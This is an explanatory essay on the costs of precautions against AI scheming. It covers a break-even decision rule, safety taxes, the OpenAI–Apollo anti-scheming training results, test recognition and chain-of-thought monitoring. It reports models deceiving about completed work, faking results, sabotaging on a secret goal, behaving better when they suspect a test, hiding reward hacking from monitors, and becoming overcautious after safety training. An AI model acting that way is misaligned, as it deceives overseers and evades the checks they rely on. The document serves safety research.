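# The costs of precautions against AI scheming, including the benefits lost through delay

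## What the precautions are and how their costs enter the decision

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a model is scheming if it hides aims its developers did not intend and behaves well in order to gain power or avoid correction. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examined whether a model might perform well in training to gain power later. He personally estimated a probability of about 25% that ordinary training of a goal-directed and sufficiently sophisticated model would produce this behavior. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, gives its human annotators a working definition that requires an agent to pursue a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power, and to deliberately hide that it is doing so. Mistakes and open refusals to follow orders do not count as scheming.

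Suppose a developer asks a model to design the training of its successor. The model deliberately builds a successor that is loyal to the model's own values but appears to evaluators to follow the developer's written specification. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, put a version of this case to language models as one of 4,174 test questions.

A scheming model behaves well while people are watching, so a developer cannot tell from good behaviour whether its model is scheming. Precautions therefore have to cover honest models too, and they take the same compute and staff time and cause the same delay in either case. The decision resembles buying insurance, except that much of what the developer gives up may be time rather than money.

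### From extra training to a halt

A precaution, in what follows, is any step that makes scheming less likely, easier to notice or less harmful. Delay counts as one. Roughly from cheapest to dearest, a developer or a government can:

1. train the model not to scheme, by changing what it reads or which behaviour earns a reward;
2. keep its written reasoning readable, so that overseers can search the text it produces on the way to an answer for signs of bad intent;
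3. check the finished model, with tests before release and monitoring afterwards;
4. restrict the release to fewer users, fewer permissions or a later date;
5. slow the development of the next model, alone or under government rules that pace the whole industry;
6. halt the improvement of frontier models.

This ranking of precautions by cost is only approximate. A six-month testing programme can easily cost more than a one-month halt, and a monitor that must approve every action of a busy coding agent may cost more than blocking the agent's access to a few sensitive systems.

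Tice and colleagues tested one of the least burdensome precautions. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1% of one model's training text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. On questions about the scenarios in those documents, this model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 45% for a model trained without them. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of base training captured most of the benefit, so a developer could apply the method to a model it already has. It is harder to say how far this helps against scheming, because the test has a small model choose which of two actions an AI assistant would take, and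 a capable schemer would know which answer to give.

### What they cost

Researchers use the terms safety tax and alignment tax for the extra cost of making an AI system safer, or the capability a developer gives up to do so. The entry on *alignment tax* at the forum LessWrong describes a range from no tax to one so high that making a system safe destroys all its performance, and the developer must choose between an unsafe system and none. For cases in between, the entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two approaches, which are to find the will to accept the tax or to do research that lowers it.

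Lost capability is the easiest part to define. *SAVeR²* (2026), a safety training method for reasoning models, compares a model's reasoning score before and after the training. The tax is the drop in score, or zero if the score holds or rises. This training targets misuse by teaching models to handle malicious requests, but the same subtraction would work for training against scheming.

Benchmark points are hard to weigh against money, however. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, drawing on his alignment work at OpenAI, proposed converting them into the extra computation a safer model needs, at the time of use, to regain its old score. If regaining it means writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. OpenAI's human evaluators preferred the output of InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions,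 to that of an untuned GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. But that training was for helpfulness, which customers notice at once, while they would not notice the absence of a hidden aim.

Checking AI models takes compute and money, as training them does. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes to measure this burden by the number of failures that testers find on a fixed budget, by the training data or compute needed to bring failures below a target, or by the capability lost in getting there. Canale models the burden as *aN*^α, where *N* is the model's size. The burden shrinks relative to a budget that grows in proportion to *N* if α is below 1, and eventually exceeds that budget if α is above 1. In tests on open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models openly stated, which is encouraging because it is below 1.

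A planted backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. This is closer to scheming, but Canale could not determine the exponent for it. Training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor when the trainer knew the trigger, but otherwise the backdoor survived safety training at four of the five model sizes. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Still, the gap suggests that the effort needed to remove a hidden behaviour depends heavily on whether anyone knows what to look for, and nobody would know this for a schemer.

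Engineering effort covers the researchers, the software and the people who rate answers. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that work did not depend on the size of the model, so its share of the total could fall as models grow. The work took about nine months for GPT-3, and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. These figures date from the early days of ChatGPT, and Leike warned against extending the trend, because methods that rely on human judges stop working when models do tasks that humans struggle to judge.

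Precautions can also weaken a company's competitive position. Customers can switch between AI providers cheaply, so Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and more people adopted the rivals, though the products differed in other ways too. A system used only for safety research inside a company has no customers to lose. If such research costs 1% as much as developing a new model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

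Companies take the competitive cost seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the developer Anthropic's stock-market filing to mean that the company will not slow its frontier work unilaterally and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. But a rival gains what one developer loses, so for society as a whole, a lost lead matters only to the extent that the company that takes it is more dangerous or less useful than the one that gave it up.

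AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* sorts these burdens differently, by whether a safer system can compete on performance, cost and date of arrival. The distinction is useful because a single technique can score very differently on each. The article rates one family of methods, which trains the most advanced systems to hold human values, as very competitive in performance and fairly competitive in cost, but slow to get working. That slowness would do little harm in a gradual economic transition, but it could rule the method out in a close race.

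Forgone benefits are the good that AI would have done during the time a precaution delays it. Accelerationists, who want faster development, include the lives AI would have saved. Unlike the other costs, forgone benefits fall mostly on people who would have used the system or gained from its discoveries, though the developer also loses some sales. They grow with the length of the delay and the value of the AI, so they are almost zero for a small change to the training data but may exceed all the other costs combined for a long halt.

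### The break-even credence

Let *p* be the credence that the model is a schemer, that is, the probability a decision-maker gives to it. Let *r* be the probability that a schemer causes a catastrophe if the developer takes no precaution, and *r′* the same probability with the precaution in place. *L* is the loss in a catastrophe and *C* the total cost of the precaution, in the same units. Without the precaution the expected loss is *prL*. With it the expected loss is *pr′L*, and somebody has also paid *C*. The precaution is worth taking if

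*pr′L* + *C* < *prL*, which is the same as *p*(*r* − *r′*)*L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by (*r* − *r′*)*L* gives the credence at which the precaution just breaks even:

*p** = *C* / ((*r* − *r′*)*L*).

Someone organising a picnic makes the same calculation when deciding whether to hire a tent. If the tent costs a tenth of the value of what rain would spoil, it is worth hiring once the chance of rain exceeds 10%. The tent keeps off all the rain, but no known precaution removes all the danger from a schemer, so the formula needs *r′*.

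Take a precaution that cuts *r* from 20% to 10%.

| Credence in scheming | Risk without the precaution | Risk with it | Risk removed | Most the precaution is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 points | 2.5% of *L* |
| 10% | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 1% of *L* |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 point | 0.1% of *L* |

If this precaution costs 0.5% of *L*, its break-even credence is 5%. Someone whose credence is 10% should take it and someone whose credence is 1% should not, even if they agree about every other number.

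Both credences have defenders. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, estimates a roughly 25% chance that the first AI systems able to replace top human experts will be schemers. By contrast, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models such as DeepSeek's R1 know a great deal about AI training and reason for long enough to plan a takeover, yet their written reasoning in ordinary training shows no sign of a plot. This is true even of a version whose developers didn't pressure the reasoning to look harmless. The absence is evidence against scheming, provided that a plot would show up in the text.

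*L* needs a dollar value before the calculation can guide spending. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value that American government agencies place on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per person. So if the catastrophe would kill everyone, the precaution in the table is worth up to $100,000 per person at a credence of 10%, and up to $10,000 at a credence of 1%. These figures leave out future generations.

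Jones also calculates what share of output a society should spend on reducing the risk. If there is a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which can be removed, the share is 15.8% a year. In most of the scenarios, it is at least 1%. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that even if the risk is about 1%, a planner who cared for everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it.

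Neither calculation isolates scheming. Jones's also covers catastrophes from malicious use, and only the part of the risk that depends on *p* belongs in the formula above. Both also depend on an assumption about how much spending reduces risk. Jones assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk, and tries values from zero to 99%. When spending does little and the risk is low, the best amount to spend can be zero. The formula likewise depends on how effective the precaution is, *r* − *r′*. Because *L* is so large, nearly any precaution that lowers a schemer's chance of success will pass the test, but one that doesn't will fail at every credence. Far more people have published estimates of *p* than of *r* − *r′*, although the result is equally sensitive to both.

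The rule also assumes that the decision is made only once. If new evidence may change *p*, it can be better to wait for it, as the picnic organiser might wait for Friday's forecast if tents cost no more then. A developer can wait to switch on a monitor, but can't publish a model's weights and wait to decide whether to withhold them, because publication can't be reversed.

### Two corrections

A precaution against one danger can raise another. If a careful developer slows down, a careless one may reach dangerous capabilities first. Write *e* for the probability of catastrophe that the precaution adds elsewhere, and suppose the loss would be equally large. The test becomes

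(*p*(*r* − *r′*) − *e*)*L* > *C*.

In the worked example, an *e* of half a percentage point halves the value of the precaution at a credence of 10%. At a credence of 1%, the precaution removes a tenth of a point and adds half a point, so it does net harm even if it costs nothing.

Reducing risk now can also leave less time to reduce it later. A plan for slowing AI down, summarised in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, considers what to do if developers' safeguards might fail against smarter systems before those systems are good enough to take over the safety work. The planners think that, in one of their scenarios, total risk is probably lowest if developers accept some early danger of losing control instead of stopping at that point, and keep more of their time for making the eventual handover safe. Jones cites a similar finding about economic growth by Aschenbrenner and Trammell.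 A society in a "time of perils" is advanced enough to endanger itself but too poor to spend enough on protection, and it may do best to grow faster and get through that period sooner.

The other correction works in favour of precautions. Forgone benefits are benefits that the model would have delivered, and a schemer would have delivered fewer of them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the whole of *C* consists of benefits that only an honest model would bring. The cost then falls due with probability 1 − *p*, and the precaution pays if

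*p*(*r* − *r′*)*L* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

This correction lowers the break-even credence from 5% to about 4.8% for the measure that costs 0.5% of *L*, and from 100% to 50% for one that costs 10% of *L*. It therefore makes little difference to low-cost measures and a good deal to a long halt. These figures assume the extreme case, which overstates the correction. Salaries and computing bills are due whether or not the model is a schemer, and a schemer that is biding its time may do years of excellent work for its customers to avoid suspicion. If *L* already includes the lost benefits of AI, adjusting *C* as well would count them twice.

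### The safety budget

The sum so far ignores who bears each part of it. In practice the developer pays for the computing and loses the customers, while the public bears nearly all of *L*, so a company that considers only its own losses will take far less precaution than the rule recommends. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026), from Redwood Research, a group that designs safeguards against scheming models, assumes that a developer can make a deployment safer by making it less useful, but is willing or able to give up only so much usefulness. That amount is its safety budget. People who want more safety can invent techniques that give more protection for the same loss of usefulness, or they can persuade the developer to give up more. A slightly bigger budget allows more safeguards, and a much bigger one allows the developer to decline to train or deploy a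 model whose risks it cannot contain.

The budget may be small because the developer feels rushed, even if it shares all its critics' concerns, or because it cares less about the risk than they do. A developer might feel rushed, for example, because a rival that would be worse is a year behind. For the rushed developer, Redwood offers several ways to define the two terms, and these match the parts of the sum above.

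One option is to define safety as the probability that the developer's own AI does not cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness as the probability that nobody else causes one. Redwood calls the corresponding dangers action risk and inaction risk; the *e* of the first correction is an increase in inaction risk. On these definitions, a bigger safety budget is not always better. If a developer already accepts one extra point of inaction risk for each point of action risk it removes, it has the balance right, and a bigger budget would make the world more dangerous. The call for bigger budgets makes sense only if developers now run too much action risk.

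Safety can instead mean how well we expect things to go if the model is a schemer, and usefulness how well we expect them to go if it is not. Redwood has used these definitions in its research on controlling untrusted models. They already include the second correction, because a precaution's costs then count only if the model is not a schemer.

Another option is to measure usefulness as speed. A precaution might set a developer back as much as if all its staff and computers worked 20% slower, so that ten months of progress took twelve and a half. This measure puts a monitoring system and a delayed launch on the same scale. But it doesn't measure how much danger the lost months add, which depends on who is trailing the developer and by how far.

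In the model, if extra capability brings a developer diminishing returns, a stronger developer devotes more of its strength to safety, so research that advances capability also increases the safety budget. Redwood thinks this effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, talk at parties and hacking. Evidence about scheming also helps, even when it doesn't make anyone more cautious in general, because it lets a developer save its costly precautions for cases where *p* is high.

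All of this assumes that somebody picks the precautions that remove the most risk for their cost. The assumption holds for the rushed developer, and for a reluctant one whose staff bargain for safety, for instance by threatening to quit, because the staff can choose what to ask for and see whether they got it. According to Redwood, it fails when a company answers to outsiders with other beliefs or priorities. Outside assessors concentrate on the dangers they can explain to their audience, so the company works on those. Legislators have to name measures in advance, choose ones that an inspector can verify, and get them past the company's lobbyists.

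A law that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover and left the method to the company would again let the company choose precautions efficiently, but Redwood does not expect such a law to work. It expects companies to run takeover risks of 10% or 20% a year, which no regulator would knowingly permit. If a company reported a risk below the legal limit, Redwood would be more inclined to doubt the report than to object to the limit.

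When a company is under outside pressure to adopt a precaution, its decision depends on the cost, how easily campaigners can explain the measure, which groups happen to like it, and whether an outsider can check that the company has done it properly. Redwood gives the last point as one reason for its interest in AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if the model is a schemer. An outside tester can attack such safeguards to see whether they break, but it is much harder to test a claim that the model has good aims.

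## Training a model not to scheme: the OpenAI and Apollo Research experiment

A developer that could give its model good aims would need fewer safeguards against bad ones. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models for deception, tried this with two reasoning models then on sale, o3 and o4-mini. Schoen and colleagues published the experiment as *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives the main results.

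Neither model could carry out a long and coherent plot, so the researchers counted covert actions, a simpler behavior in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model takes a covert action if it checks ten items on a list of a hundred and then reports that it checked them all. Such an action may not be part of an attempt to gain power or a plan that extends beyond the conversation.

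### How the training works

Deliberative alignment is an OpenAI technique that teaches a model a set of written rules and trains it to reason from them before acting. The rules against scheming take up a page at most. The first forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report breaches, to treat doubtful cases as breaches, and to refuse and alert a human if it cannot comply. The model may not override the rules by arguing that the end justifies the means.

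Apollo's chief executive described the procedure in a talk: Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*. It has four steps.

1. The researchers put the rules in the model's prompt and have it attempt many tasks that tempt it to deceive.
2. They keep only the attempts in which the model acted honestly and gave the rules as its reason. Perhaps 1,000 of 10,000 would survive, Hobbhahn told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.
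3. They take the rules out of the prompt and train the model to reproduce the reasoning and actions they kept, so that it has to know the rules by heart.
4. They let the model practise on similar tasks and reward it for honest actions. Nobody grades the reasoning at this stage, because a model that earns rewards for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it for show.

Each training task came with a rule that the model had to break to finish. The right response was to stop and say that it couldn't finish without breaking the rule. Before the training, the models often broke the rule and hid that they had. Because a model could also earn full marks by refusing every task, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could finish honestly.

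The tests were deliberately unlike the training tasks. Different researchers built 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, covering sabotage, falsified logs, deliberate underperformance and other kinds of deception. In one, the model has to compress a file further than is possible. Some models made up a quantum compression algorithm and claimed success.

### What changed

Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction. The counts are conservative because people read the reasoning behind every suspicious run and kept only those in which the model plainly decided to deceive. Hobbhahn thinks a looser count would roughly double every figure.

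The improvement was much smaller in conversations typical of real ChatGPT use, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured deception differently there, so the two reductions are not strictly comparable, and it does not fully understand why they differ. Still, users benefit when training stops an assistant from lying about finished work, even if no model ever schemes, so that part of the benefit doesn't depend on *p*.

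In most of the remaining covert runs, the model reasoned as if it had never seen the rules. Sometimes it cited the rule against lying and then lied. Very rarely it made up a rule that allowed lying.

The researchers also gave o4-mini a secret goal, to sabotage GPT-5, and then put it through the anti-scheming training. Afterwards it sabotaged GPT-5 much less often, and when it did, it tended to do so openly. In one run it announced the sabotage, carried it out and then emailed people about it. This is the best evidence in the experiment that the training can do more than teach a model to hide its scheming, though the researchers could still find situations that brought the secret sabotage back. They also had not trained the model to resist the anti-scheming training. Hobbhahn contrasts this with earlier work on "sleeper agents", in which researchers told a model to resist its safety training.

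### The bill

The rules themselves took little work. Hobbhahn said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can We Stop AI Deception?* that Apollo and OpenAI settled them about a month into the project and never revised them in response to test results, because tuning them to the tests would have made the tests worthless. A developer that updates its rules after every new failure avoids some embarrassment but can no longer rely on its tests.

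Six full-time staff spent several days doing nothing but reading thousands of transcripts of the models' written reasoning, the longest about as long as *Macbeth*. Apollo could have used a language model to judge the transcripts, but sceptics could then have doubted its judgements. To check that the training tasks rewarded the right behaviour, the team ran each one with a "saint" agent, which never cheats, and a "devil" agent, which always does. OpenAI ran all the training and gave Apollo about six months of access to reasoning that it hides from customers.

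Hobbhahn gives the compute used for the anti-scheming training only as a ratio. To see whether later training would undo the effect, the researchers trained the model further with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using more than 100 times the compute of the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%. The share of runs in which the model cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. A developer may therefore have to repeat the anti-scheming training after each large round of other training, but repeating it after a round as large as the coding one would add less than 1% to that round's compute.

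Neither OpenAI's summary nor Hobbhahn's talk gives capability scores from before and after the training. Some loss of usefulness is intended, since a model that used to finish a task by cheating now stops and asks. Customers care more about how often the trained models refuse work they could have done honestly, and the training includes solvable tasks to reduce such refusals.

### Reasoning ability lost to other safety training

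Other kinds of safety training have made models much less capable. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests. They used 1,000 examples in one of two styles. The first pairs each harmful question with a short stock thought and a flat refusal. In the second, from the SafeChain dataset, the model reasons at length before declining. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

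| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals left the model performing worse than it had before it learned to reason. This training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so the amount of computing a precaution requires can be a very poor guide to how much is lost by using it.

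These losses may not carry over to anti-scheming training, and Huang and colleagues' own results suggest why. A second model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, lost only one percentage point on a benchmark of PhD-level questions after training on the reasoned refusals. The text of those refusals came from a larger model of the same family, and the researchers suspect that examples close to a model's own way of reasoning do less damage. In deliberative alignment the examples are the model's own. (The second model also became less safe than the first, with harmful answers falling only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the low price may partly reflect a weaker treatment.)

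Another difference is that Huang and colleagues only had their models imitate examples, all of which ended in a refusal, whereas o3 and o4-mini also practised on tasks they were supposed to finish. Both OpenAI models had already been through safety training, and may have lost some reasoning ability before the experiment began. These differences make a loss of 31 points unlikely. But the most likely loss from anti-scheming training seems to be too much caution in ordinary office work. A mathematics benchmark would miss that, because its problems involve no rules to break and nobody to deceive.

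Researchers have found ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *SAVeR²* trains the model in much the same order as deliberative alignment, first by having it imitate safe reasoning and then by reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a slight loss in performance usually remains. The documents that Tice and colleagues added to pre-training caused a similarly small loss.

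### Models that recognise the test

Anti-scheming training also makes its own results harder to check. o3 wrote that it might be in a test of its honesty or alignment in about 2% of runs before the training and 4% or 5% afterwards. Part of this increase would have happened anyway, because the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in an OpenAI run that trained only for capability. Safety training may make other models' results even harder to check. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised Apollo's tests in 54% of runs on the strictest measure, and Hobbhahn's understanding in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* is that this came mostly from the model's alignment training.

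Recognizing a test makes models less likely to act covertly. When the researchers deleted remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%.

Models' explicit recognition that they were being tested could not explain the thirtyfold reduction. If it became more common by three runs in a hundred, and all of those runs turned honest as a result, o3's rate would have fallen only from 13% to about 12.6%. Recognition that a model never writes down is harder to rule out. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) studied a model whose behaviour depends on whether it is being observed. On an outside benchmark, this model mentioned being tested in at most 1% of runs, compared with 6% to 23% for the ordinary model it came from. A low rate of such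 remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't changing its behaviour when observed.

Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours that the researchers wanted to check whether the thought of being tested changes a model's behaviour more after the training than before. If it does, the model has probably learned to be careful around testers. But the trained models misbehaved so rarely, he said, that the result would have been mostly noise.

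### From a separate lesson to the whole of training

OpenAI still teaches its models written principles and has them reason from those principles, but it now applies this approach much more broadly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model released that September, describes alignment work that runs from choosing pre-training text to grading reinforcement learning. The model works through many varied examples of how the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, applies in practice. The description of this training mentions no separate anti-scheming stage. That makes the safety tax harder to measure, because there is no longer a finished model from just before the anti-scheming training to compare with the one after it.

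Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When Apollo gave both models a research task that tempted them to falsify data, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But Astra also wrote that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the rate rose to 50.6%. Apollo had three days for the work, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Meta has the same difficulty with Muse Spark, which in May 2026 showed the highest rate of test recognition that Apollo had yet seen, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*.

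One remedy is to build tests that are harder to recognise, which costs more. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, reconstructed the files and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and Sol took 73. OpenAI judged that neither model did anything as part of a broader misaligned plan, the category closest to scheming. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. The imitation was still imperfect, since the rate in the original work was 0.76%.

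### If the training teaches concealment

A model punished for cheating may become honest or may become more careful to avoid being caught, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two look the same from the outside. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to tell them apart, developed by researchers at Apollo and OpenAI. They train two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learns that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards honesty while OpenAI's leaders want the task finished. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then face a task they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases.

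A late version of o3, from a run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the tendency to do what the grader rewards had grown during training. Neither version went through anti-scheming training, and a model can pursue high scores without scheming. But honesty training may mainly teach such a model what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that in the 2025 experiment, anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

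This possibility reduces the expected benefit in the decision rule but not the cost. In the earlier example, a 10% credence in scheming and a 20% chance that a schemer causes a catastrophe give a risk of 2%. Suppose that training that works halves the credence, which lowers the risk to 1%. Training that only teaches concealment leaves the credence at 10%, and it may raise a schemer's chance of causing a catastrophe to, say, 25%, because testers and monitors miss more. The risk then rises to 2.5%. If there is a one in three chance that the training only teaches concealment, it lowers the risk by half a percentage point on average, half as much as if it were sure to work. If that chance is above two in three, the training raises the risk on average, so it does net harm even if it has no cost.

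These numbers are invented, and the experiment gives some reason to put the probability of pure concealment well below two in three, since the model with a secret goal mostly gave up the sabotage or confessed to it. Developers are more likely to err by relaxing too soon. A developer that took the thirtyfold reduction at face value might cut its credence from 10% to about 0.3%, and would then drop any other precaution worth taking only above 5%. Hobbhahn, by contrast, calls the result a tiny step in the right direction, and says he might learn almost nothing about the kind of scheming he worries about even from a rate of zero on these tests.

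## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Schoen and colleagues used o3's written reasoning to tell deliberate deception from mistakes. Such reasoning is one of the few places where a schemer's aims might show before it acts on them. Reasoning models write this text anyway, so the developer spends nothing extra to produce it. But keeping it informative requires the developer to forgo some practices, and the benefits lost by forgoing them are growing.

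### Why the text can give a schemer away

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each word it writes. To solve a problem that needs more steps than that, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so a long plan has to pass through text that an overseer can read. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers invest in searching this text for the intent to misbehave. They also warned that such searches miss some misbehaviour, and that an ordinary design decision may be enough to make this monitoring ineffective.

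Much of the evidence that monitoring a model's reasoning works comes from models cheating on programming tasks. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, to look for reward hacking, which means earning a task's reward without doing the task. Reading the reasoning can work far better than looking at actions and outputs alone. A weaker model can do the reading, which helps keep costs down, but *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) cites a monitoring overhead that in some cases reaches 20% of the cost of running the model.

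The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that monitoring can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions as well as scheming, so only part of the cost of keeping reasoning readable should be attributed to precautions against scheming.

The information in a model's written reasoning limits how much reading it can improve a monitor's accuracy. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with one that reads only the prompt. The first monitor's accuracy exceeds the second's by at most √(2*I*), where *I* is the information, in natural units, that the reasoning carries about the behaviour in question beyond what the prompt already reveals. The gain is at most 20 percentage points when *I* is 0.02,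 and there is no gain when *I* is zero.

They also prove that monitoring can fail even when the reasoning shapes the answer. A model may need every line of its reasoning to write a program, yet those lines may contain nothing about the property the monitor is meant to detect. This weakens the working-memory argument somewhat. A schemer that has to write out a long plan will probably expose it, but one that only has to remember which side it is on may not need to write that down.

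### The training signal a developer forgoes

Developers can train a model by penalising it whenever a monitor spots cheating in its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a little of this training produces agents that are more capable and better aligned, but that with too much of it, agents keep cheating and stop writing about it. The paper suggests that developers might have to forgo the gain to keep the reasoning readable, and calls this loss a monitorability tax.

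Google ran into the same problem by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not feed into any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning during training, while solution features that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

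Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a comparison with a similar run in which Google hid the reasoning from the grader. Talk of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the grader's access to the reasoning caused the change in the other one.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, silent ones became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). Anyone who judged the run by how often the model talked about cheating would have thought it had greatly improved. The text still had some use, since the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But mild, unintended pressure was enough to triple the silent share, even though this model had no plot to hide.

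OpenAI has also graded written reasoning by mistake. It investigated and concluded that the affected models were unlikely to have become much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this conclusion, and OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the incident had caused the reviewer. OpenAI now has a system that detects such grading automatically. Hiding the reasoning from graders takes little effort, but a large training operation has many graders, and someone has to keep checking all of them.

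Leaving the written reasoning ungraded may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained on tasks where they could cheat. In some runs the researchers added a KL penalty, which is commonly used to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. Those models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. But dropping the penalty also has a drawback, because the models trained without it showed more misalignment outside the original tasks.

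Some researchers want to train readability back in. Anwar and colleagues add a reward for reasoning that helps to predict the answer. For each problem *x* the model makes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning *z* and its answer *o*. The reward for attempt *i* rises with

log π(*oᵢ* | *zᵢ*, *x*) − log [ (1/16) Σₖ π(*oᵢ* | *zₖ*, *x*) ],

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer. The first term uses the attempt's own reasoning, and the second averages over the reasoning of all 16 attempts. The difference is near zero if any of the other texts would have led to the same answer just as readily, as happens when the reasoning is mere decoration.

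One experiment tested the new reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, using hard mathematics problems. The grader wrongly accepted any negative number, and a monitor rewarded reasoning that looked honest. Without the new reward, the model learned to satisfy both the grader and the monitor by writing plausible working and then cheating. With it, the model cheated less and its reasoning became more open. The extra computing is modest but not trivial. Scoring 16 answers against 16 texts takes 256 evaluations per problem, though scoring an answer takes much less computing than writing one.

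*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes another method, which substantially restored readability in models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to read. It also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that had not been altered this way. Watts and Sokol are wary of training for readable reasoning in general, because training pressure on the text can teach a model concealment and readable text need not be honest. A developer relying on this method would want evidence that it works on a model with something to hide.

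### A smaller model that writes more

OpenAI's researchers also use the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to make a model easier to monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) considers replacing a large model with a smaller one that can reach the same score by reasoning for longer. This takes more computation, but the smaller model does more of its work in writing, and the researchers found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

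The compute behind an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes, *T*. At equal capability the tax is therefore about

(*N*ₛₘₐₗₗ × *T*ₛₘₐₗₗ) / (*N*ₗₐᵣgₑ × *T*ₗₐᵣgₑ) − 1.

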